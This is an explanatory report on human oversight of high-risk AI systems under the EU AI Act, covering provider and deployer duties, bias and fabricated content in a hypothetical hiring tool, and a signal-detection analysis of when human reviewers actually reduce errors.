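# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems as a safeguard against bias and false AI-generated information

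## What human oversight is and what it is meant to correct

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who can understand its outputs and can disregard them, correct them or stop the system. Laws and policies often require it where a mistaken or unfair output could deny someone a job or a loan, or harm their health. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for high-risk AI systems, which are safety parts of regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, uses the system in its professional work and assigns a reviewer to check the outputs.

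In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not providing oversight, because the role must be assigned to someone trained for it. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation can appoint a reviewer and still have no effective oversight.

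### A hiring tool with two faults

Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks job applicants and writes a short summary of each CV. It ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and one summary mentions an employment gap that is not in the applicant's CV. Similar faults to both occur in real systems.

The ranking shows bias, a systematic tendency to treat members of some groups worse without good reason. A disparity is any measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whether or not there is a good reason for it. If the tool shortlisted 10% of the women and 20% of the men, that would be a disparity, and it might come from differences in the applications. That explanation is ruled out here because the candidates are equally qualified. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study of oversight and fairness, distinguishes individual fairness, under which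 people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, under which groups get proportionally similar outcomes. The hiring tool violates individual fairness, and whether it also violates group fairness depends on who applied.

Training data is the best-known source of bias. A model trained on an employer's past choices also learns the employer's preferences, even if the data has no field for gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts the standard example, a CV-ranking model at Amazon that became public knowledge in 2018. The model had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

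The choice of target is a less obvious source of bias. No dataset records who would have been a good employee, so the developer of a hiring tool has to pick a measurable substitute, such as past hiring decisions or performance ratings. If the developer picks unbroken years of service, the tool will mark down people who are likely to take parental leave, and it will do so more reliably the better it predicts. Cleaner data would not help, because the fault lies in the target the developer chose.

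Tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also bring in associations from their general training text. Researchers look for these by changing only the identity on a CV. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) presents the same CV for a senior sales assistant in versions for different groups, and the white male version is headed "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)". If the ranking changes by more than the chance variation between runs, the identity cues caused the change.

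In the example, the tool disadvantages women, but real tools vary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a benchmark called JobFair, in which seven of ten language models showed significant bias against male candidates in at least one industry. Other studies found the opposite, possibly because of how the researchers framed the task or how employers worded the job description. A reviewer who watches only for harm to women may miss bias against men.

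The invented gap is an example of false AI-generated information, which means false or misleading content from an AI system, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A language model writes by producing likely next words. This procedure doesn't check sentences against the CV, so a model can mention an employment gap simply because CV summaries are likely to contain one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that using models to fill in sparse CVs can similarly turn "plausible model knowledge into false biographical evidence". The review also reports that models still have trouble extracting information from CVs in varied layouts and languages, even when their output has the correct format, so a misplaced date could produce a gap too.

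*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) reports that a fully automated pipeline made up missing identity details in 6 of 60 outputs. The CVs it processed had no names or contact details, to protect privacy. The researchers worry most about the later steps, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. An invented certificate becomes the basis for an interview question and then for the feedback on the answer. If the hiring tool ranks applicants using its summaries, a gap invented in a summary will lower the applicant's place, and an interviewer may later ask the applicant to explain it.

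In the example, the ranking is biased and the summary contains the falsehood. For gender, this fits what *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found in an earlier generation of models, whose summaries hardly differed when the researchers changed the gender on a CV. But summaries can also differ by group without containing anything false. Changing the race made more difference than changing the gender, and for one model, Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the statistical tests found a significant difference between summaries.

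### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead distinguish the two with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it.

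A small design change can move a person from being in the loop to being on the loop. Suppose the hiring tool sends a rejection only once a recruiter approves it. The recruiter is then in the loop. If the tool instead sends the rejection after an hour unless the recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop, even with the same screen and perhaps the same hour to review it. When the recruiter is away for the afternoon, the tool sends no rejections under the approval rule but sends all of them under the objection rule. An older scale of automation levels treats approval and veto as neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them, and the hiring example supports their view.

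For a person on the loop, timing also matters. With what Baum and Laux call synchronous control, a reviewer can step in before a particular output takes effect, even if that means working through a batch some hours later. With asynchronous control, the reviewer reads last month's logs and has the tool adjusted, which helps only later applicants. With anticipatory control, someone sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the tool may never reject an applicant for an employment gap alone, and revises them based on how the tool behaves.

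Baum and Laux also make the debatable claim that human oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, for someone with the preparation and the power to intervene. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every ranking without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. They have in mind the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and which lawyers widely read as requiring a human in the chain. They are right that rubber-stamping is not oversight, but it does not follow that oversight is always on the loop. A recruiter who must approve each rejection, and who reads the CV first, is doing what most people would call oversight. The AI Act's own article on oversight also includes an in-the-loop role. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer of remote biometric identification generally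 may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

They answer that one person can hold both roles. They add that combining them is awkward because someone who helps run a process has less distance from it and is open to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

### Checks before deployment and checks in use

Human oversight takes place while a system is in use, but much of the work against bias and false information comes earlier, when the provider selects the data, runs matched CVs through the tool and counts the unsupported statements in its summaries. Such tests can reveal a bias across thousands of CVs that no recruiter would notice after reading forty. But they cannot cover every applicant, and Corrêa and colleagues stress that the provider may not know where and on whom the deployer will use the tool. Article 14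 therefore directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

Oversight of an AI system in use can extend beyond checking individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues describe a real-time layer, where a reviewer corrects single outputs, and a systemic layer, where someone studies the system's behaviour over days or weeks and has it retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for enforcing law and contracts. In the hiring example, a recruiter can catch the invented gap by checking the CV, but the bias in the ranking is visible mainly in figures for the whole applicant pool, which that recruiter may never see.

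### Why put a person there

The most familiar reason for human oversight is to correct errors. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of border control, where AI systems analyse airline passenger records to pick out potential criminals. The systems yield only probabilities, so police officers review each analysis before deciding whether to investigate a passenger further. In the hiring case, the reviewer would delete the invented gap and move the underrated women up. This reason is also the most vulnerable to challenge, because it holds only as long as people catch faults that another program would not. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that societies might keep humans involved even if software could oversee the systems, which would require a justification other than correcting errors.

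One such ground is a person's individual circumstances. Suppose the gap had been real and the applicant had spent it caring for a dying parent. The summary would be accurate, and the ranking might treat men and women alike, but the low rank could still be wrong for this person. A reviewer can ask about the gap and consider the reason for it, even if the tool has no field for that information.

Corrêa and colleagues discuss this as empathy, the ability to understand and respond to another person's emotions and circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability or trouble at home, and offers extra time or another form of exam. A reviewer can use judgement to take account of a missing fact without feeling anything about it, but empathy gives the reviewer a reason to look for that fact.

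Both arguments have a drawback. Fairness, as Corrêa and colleagues say, involves treating people by consistent standards. A recruiter who is free to relax a rule for one person can also reintroduce bias. They may forgive one applicant's employment gap because the story is moving, but not forgive the next applicant, whose life is harder to imagine.

Accountability is a separate reason for oversight, and it would apply even if the reviewer never changed an output. An AI system has no legal personality, cannot compensate anyone, and is not deterred by the prospect of having to pay. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis, the patient has someone to hold answerable for the result. But it is fair to blame reviewers only if they had the power to change the outcome. Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed reviewers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and warn that they may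 bear too much of the burden. A recruiter who has a minute per file and sees only the summary could be held responsible for a decision that the tool had, in practice, already made.

Legal scholars often add human autonomy to these reasons, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not state that aim. Article 14 refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of those rights, so the biased ranking falls directly within the article's purpose. The invented gap falls within it because it harms the applicant.

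### From ethics guidelines to law

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find no explicit mention of "human oversight" in the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, only a demand that people be able to retrace how a system reached its decision. The fuller concept came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 experts set up by the Commission. On 8 April 2019 the group presented its guidelines, which are summarised on the Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The first of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", which an organisation could meet with a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command". A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all. The guidelines were not binding, and the experts regarded oversight as one safeguard among several, so more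 intensive testing might make up for weaker supervision.

In February 2020 the Commission adopted the guidelines' approach in a white paper. Griesel and Matschak recount its examples of oversight. A person might have to validate an output before it takes effect, or might review it afterwards and revise the decision. Someone might watch the system live and be able to disable it. Designers might build in limits at which the system hands over to a human. Baum and Laux's categories cover most of these examples. But their asynchronous control changes only future decisions, so the categories have no obvious place for a review that reverses a decision already in effect, which is the oversight that matters to a rejected applicant who asks for a second look.

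The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* traced the requirements for high-risk systems to the 2019 guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. The Commission expected oversight, together with testing and risk management, to protect fundamental rights by "minimising the risk of erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions" in employment and other critical areas. That phrase covers both faults of the hiring tool, but only where they affect a decision. The passage, written a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, does not mention false text as a danger in its own right.

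The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulators' efforts elsewhere. The Act's oversight requirements do not apply yet. According to the annotated copy of *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

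## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act's oversight duties for providers and deployers apply only to AI systems classified as high-risk under Article 6. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets that article and give dozens of examples. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

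### Two routes to high-risk status

One way an AI system qualifies as high-risk is under product safety rules. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, narrowed these rules. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including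 the one on oversight, where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

The hiring tool is high-risk by the other route, which runs through Annex III. This annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas.

| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, supply of water, gas and electricity |
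| Education and vocational training | Admissions, evaluation of learning outcomes |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers |
| Essential private and public services | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Visa and asylum applications, risk assessment of people seeking entry |
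| Justice and democratic processes | Assistance to judges, influence on elections |

Only the listed uses within each area are high-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company whose advertising recommends its general-purpose chatbot to recruiters can't avoid the classification by ruling out hiring in its terms of service. If a provider has excluded hiring from its chatbot's intended purpose and an employer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's obligations.

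Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but hardly affect the decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

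In recruitment, the European Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews or confirms a lawyer's bar membership. Providers judge whether their systems qualify and must document their reasoning, but no system that profiles people can qualify. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The hiring tool does this when it ranks applicants by suitability, so its provider can't claim an exemption.

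### Why adding a reviewer does not change the classification

The European Commission's draft classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, which human review doesn't change. The Commission therefore does not accept the argument that a tool which only advises recruiters should escape the strict rules because it is safer than one that rejects people by itself. In one of the draft's examples, a matching system ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to review and override the ranking. The Commission still classifies the system as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

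Another example is background-check software, which flags things like unexplained employment gaps. A person is supposed to review each case, but in high-volume hiring the employer may set flagged applicants aside before anyone opens their files.

The Commission's position makes sense because oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. If a promise of oversight removed that status, a provider could escape the duty to build a system that people can oversee by saying that someone would oversee it.

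Human involvement can still matter in a limited way, as evidence that the system does only procedural or preparatory work. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but a tool that recommends a decision on the case is not, even if the officer reads the recommendation carefully.

Splitting the product into modules doesn't avoid the classification either. Modules that together materially influence a decision count as one system, so the hiring tool's summaries share the classification of the ranking they feed. A summary tool sold separately is harder to classify. The draft exempts software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, and it suggests that a tool displaying "unaltered employment history" may not be covered. A provider could argue that a neutral summary is similar. The word "unaltered" weakens that argument, since a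 summary rewrites the CV, but if the argument succeeded, the Act would impose no oversight duty for the tool that invented the gap.

The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the European Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The draft covers only classification. In it, the Commission announced separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Guidance on the oversight article would belong in those.

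### False information and point 8 of Annex III

Annex III has no high-risk category for misinformation or other false content, so a chatbot that invents facts or a program that writes fake news articles is not high-risk for that reason alone. The invented employment gap comes under the oversight rules because it appears in a recruitment tool. Some other AI-generated content comes under the transparency rules in Article 50, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

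Point 8 of Annex III, on courts and elections, comes closest to a rule about false information. Its first part covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission reads this as including software that drafts judgments or analyses the facts of a case to suggest precedents, but not ordinary legal search engines.

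The exclusions from point 8 matter more for false information. Tools for the parties' lawyers are excluded because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. A program that invents a precedent for a lawyer's brief is therefore not high-risk under this point, even though the judge will read the brief. Software that transcribes hearings is also excluded because its purpose is to record, not to analyse, although the Commission acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. The software could be covered if it also summarised the key arguments. Chatbots on court websites and programs that turn judgments into plain-language summaries for the public are excluded too. Classification depends on a tool's purpose, so all of these tools fall outside point 8 even though their mistakes could mislead people badly.

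The second part of point 8 covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for campaign logistics. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the output is true, so a system built to send persuasive messages to voters is covered even if every message is accurate. A general chatbot that gives someone the wrong polling date is probably not covered, because its provider did not intend it to influence voting.

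### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets the standard for oversight, and most of it concerns how the provider builds and supplies the system. Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's official text, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. If the hiring tool showed recruiters only a score and gave them no way to reach the CV, its provider would have failed to meet this requirement, and the employer could not fully make up for it by being careful. The paragraph does not set a measure of effectiveness, such as a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

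Paragraph 2 directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so a provider can't substitute oversight for work such as testing the data for bias. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a busy recruiter reading only the ten highest-ranked CVs when the instructions say to read them all.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the hiring tool, a built-in measure might block any rejection until the recruiter has opened the applicant's CV. For a measure carried out by the employer, a second recruiter might recheck a sample of rejected applicants each week. The provider still has to identify the employer's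 measure before selling the tool, because the employer can't be expected to know where the tool is weak.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
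- to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse an output;
- to intervene in the system's operation, or to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two abilities differ in scale. A recruiter overrides an output by moving one woman up the list, but interrupts the system by halting a batch of rejections. How to halt a system safely depends on the product. For a hiring tool, it presumably means sending no further rejections, but switching off an insulin pump could itself harm the patient.

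A reviewer may have all five abilities and still approve every faulty ranking. The requirement on automation bias is especially modest, since reviewers need only be able to remain aware of the tendency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further in a non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test users' judgement and whether they trust it too much. It also recommends training that ends with a test of understanding.

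Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to organise it. Neither article imposes a duty on the individual reviewer. AESIA's guide is therefore less convincing on responsibility, because the agency reads Article 14's passage on automation bias as a reminder that final responsibility for a prediction or decision lies with the people who interact with the system. This reading would increase the burden that Corrêa and colleagues already consider too heavy for appointed reviewers.

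Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification separately, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies use this technology, so the exception could remove the second check in many of the cases where a false match would do most harm. The other four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply in those cases. The two-person rule does not cover hiring, so one recruiter may oversee a hiring tool alone.

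### From the design file to the recruiter's screen

Article 14 complements the Act's requirements on data, instructions and accuracy. For the hiring tool, the provider starts by preparing technical documentation to show that the system meets the requirements. In it, the provider describes the tool's purpose and design and assesses which oversight measures the tool needs. In AESIA's guide, the deployer also takes part at this stage, by working out which legal requirements its business process must meet and running acceptance tests before putting the system to use.

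Article 10 requires providers to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article also covers the assumptions behind the data, including what the data are supposed to measure, so it applies to a badly chosen target.

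Testing for bias can require sensitive data. A provider can't check whether a hiring tool marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin without some information about their origin. EU privacy law treats this information as a special category of data and largely prohibits processing it. A person's sex is not in a special category, so checking the tool for bias against women is legally simpler. The European Parliament and Council moved the permission to use special categories of data into a new Article 4a. A provider may use such data only when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

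Under Article 15, the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it. The article doesn't specify which metrics to use, so the provider of the hiring tool could measure its ranking against past hiring decisions. A tool that reproduces the employer's old preference for men would then look accurate. The summaries need a separate measure, such as the share of statements that the CV doesn't support, because a recruiter who sees only a figure for the ranking has no warning that the summaries may contain invented gaps.

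That warning should reach the employer through the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. The instructions must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how to interpret the output and describe the oversight measures from Article 14. Useful instructions for the hiring tool would include a warning to recruiters that summaries sometimes contain dates not found in the CV, and the results of tests with matched CVs of men and women.

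Whether these requirements help depends on what the recruiter sees on screen. One of AESIA's examples, a system for granting public aid, carries over well to hiring. AESIA advises that officials who grant aid should see, in plain language, how accurate the system's predictions have been and how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics. A recruiter with the equivalent information could see how the tool had ranked applicants with similar qualifications, and might then notice the bias against women.

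AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the output to be different. Suppose the recruiter's screen showed that an applicant would rank twelve places higher without the employment gap. The recruiter would then know that the gap affected the ranking and would have a reason to check the CV, which shows no gap. The same explanation would be much less useful against the bias in the ranking, unless the tool could also show how the applicant would rank if the applicant were a man.

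### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This excludes some common arrangements, such as requiring a recruiter to get a manager's permission for every override, which leaves the recruiter without authority. A recruiter who has never hired for the job in question may also lack competence. Support can reasonably include time to review each file, though the article sets no minimum and leaves the employer free to organise its own staff.

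The duty in Article 26 to appoint competent reviewers is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the European Parliament and Council relaxed in 2026. Under the general rule, providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amending law did not change Article 26, so an employer can't rely on the general rule when choosing who will oversee a high-risk system.

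The employer has other duties that make oversight possible or give people outside the process a chance to ask questions:

- it must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- it must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them;
- it must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

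Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the tool in use. If the employer has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

If recruiters keep finding invented gaps in the hiring tool's output, the employer can report the pattern to the provider, which can look for the cause.

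The bias against women is harder to deal with. If a comparison of outcomes for men and women pointed to discrimination, the employer would have grounds to suspend the tool. But Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions don't include comparing shortlisting rates, the employer may never produce the figures that would trigger the duty to suspend.

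The 2026 amendment removes one obstacle to such comparisons. Article 4a now also allows deployers to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under the same strict conditions as providers. The European Parliament and Council added that this permission creates no obligation. An employer therefore has a legal way to find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but it does not have to do so unless another rule requires it.

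Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers' credit, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this for a hiring tool.

### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

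The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the technical standards and guidance that providers need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. They believed that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

Delays in setting standards support the first reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

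The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the readiness of this support. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the final law sets fixed dates instead. This lets providers plan ahead, but the duties will begin even if the oversight standard is still missing. Providers would then have to work out for themselves what effective oversight requires.

Many existing tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the European Commission's draft, but there is no such deadline for private employers. In 2031 a company could still be ranking applicants with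 a tool from 2027 that was not designed for human oversight, though discrimination and data protection law would still apply to its decisions.

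## How a reviewer catches a faulty output

Article 14 sets no measure of effective oversight. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to analyse how well reviewers catch errors, in which they include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They argue that oversight lowers risk only if reviewers detect these errors reliably. The theory separates two reasons for missing an error. A reviewer may be unable to tell a faulty output from a sound one, or may notice that something looks odd but not think it odd enough to reject.

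### Sensitivity and threshold

Two numbers describe a reviewer's record. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects.

The hit rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches, means little by itself, because a recruiter who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone sees 25 faces again and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. That person may have a perfect memory or none at all, and only a test that includes new faces can show which. A test of reviewers likewise has to include sound outputs as well as faulty ones.

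In the theory, every output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary. Some accurate summaries look strange, and some invented employment gaps look perfectly ordinary. If we plot the impressions from sound outputs, they form a bell curve, and those from faulty outputs form a second bell curve further along the scale. The curves overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and reject whatever looks worse than that. Two formulas recover this hidden picture from the two rates:

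*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

*c* = −(*z*(H) + *z*(F)) / 2

The function *z* gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves, and a reviewer who only guesses has a *d′* of zero. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before rejecting an output.

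Wixted compares two people on the memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first averages 84% correct and the second 74%, but both have a *d′* of 2, so the second person recognises faces just as well but says "yes" more readily.

An employer needs to know whether a reviewer's mistakes come from low sensitivity or from the threshold. If sensitivity is low, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* training people to notice the signs of discrimination. If the threshold is the problem, they suggest correcting people's beliefs about how common discrimination is.

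### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose the hiring tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are faulty and 950 are sound. A recruiter with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a *d′* of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 0.4. This recruiter catches 35 faults, misses 15 and wrongly rejects 95 sound outputs. Only 27% of the overrides are correct, because there are 19 sound outputs for every faulty one and even a modest false-alarm rate produces many mistakes.

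The same recruiter could demand more evidence before rejecting an output. The table shows the results at three thresholds, all with the same sensitivity.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| Strict | 47% | 3% | 24 | 29 | 55 |
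| Very strict | 22% | 0.5% | 11 | 5 | 44 |

Total errors here are the missed faults plus the sound outputs wrongly rejected. Compared with no review, the moderate threshold more than doubles total errors, and even the strict one slightly increases them. The very strict threshold is close to the best this recruiter can do. It cuts total errors from 50 to 44, of which 39 are faulty outputs the recruiter lets through.

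A short derivation shows where the limit lies. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are faulty. Without review, the share of errors is *p*. With review, it is *p*(1 − H) for the missed faults plus (1 − *p*)F for the wrongful rejections. Review therefore lowers the total only if (1 − *p*)F is smaller than *p*H, which gives the break-even rule:

H / F > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With 5% faulty outputs, the right-hand side is 19. The recruiter's ratio is 7 at the moderate threshold, about 16 at the strict one and 44 at the very strict one. Put more simply, the rule is that review lowers total errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

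The better the AI system, the harder this condition is to meet. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, the ratio must exceed 99, so a reviewer who catches 70% of faults can wrongly reject at most 0.7% of the sound outputs. At the moderate threshold, the recruiter in the example would help only if more than 12.5% of the tool's outputs were faulty.

An experiment on heart sounds fits this pattern. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. Because there were only two possible answers, rejecting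 a wrong one always gave the right one, so the break-even rule applies directly.

In the first block, the physicians fell short of the break-even ratio of 9. They got 81% right where the AI system alone got 90%, so they must have overruled it in at least 9.5% of the cases where it was correct. In the later blocks, where faults were common, they did better than the system, but in the last block, where all the advice was wrong, they rejected only 58% of it. Physicians who classified the recordings before seeing any advice did better unaided than the assisted physicians did in those later blocks. Schlicker and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards for successful oversight: the reviewed results should be better than the AI system's alone, or at least no worse than those of people working without it. The break-even rule covers only the comparison with the AI system.

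The break-even rule also assumes that a reviewer who catches a fault replaces it with the right answer, so a detected fault that nobody corrects counts as a miss. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, gives reason to doubt that reviewers make these corrections. Experts rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the system's were wrong. They objected to 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the system's ratings and to 10% of its correct outputs. At that ratio of 4.4, review lowers total errors only if more than about 19% of the ratings are faulty. The experts caught 55% of ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two.

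### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far a missed fault and a wrongful rejection have counted equally, which is often unrealistic. If a missed fault costs M and a wrongful rejection costs R, the condition becomes:

H / F > (1 − *p*)R / (*p*M)

Suppose the recruiter is checking 1,000 sentences in the CV summaries and deletes any that look doubtful. A false sentence can lose an applicant the job, while deleting a true one may do little harm because the CV is still in the file. If a false sentence is 20 times as bad, the ratio needed for review to help falls from 19 to 0.95, and anyone who does better than guessing will help. Counting the loss of a true sentence as 1, the 50 false sentences do 1,000 units of harm without review. Total harm falls to about 560 with the strict threshold and 395 with the moderate one. The moderate threshold is now better than the strict one, so the recruiter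 should be more suspicious.

This reasoning has limits because some true sentences matter more than others. Deleting "holds a nursing licence" from the summary of a nurse's CV could do as much damage as inventing a gap. The harm from a mistake also depends on which decision the recruiter overturns. Wrongly overturning a rejection wastes an hour on an interview, but wrongly removing an applicant from the shortlist may deprive them of a job, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before removing someone.

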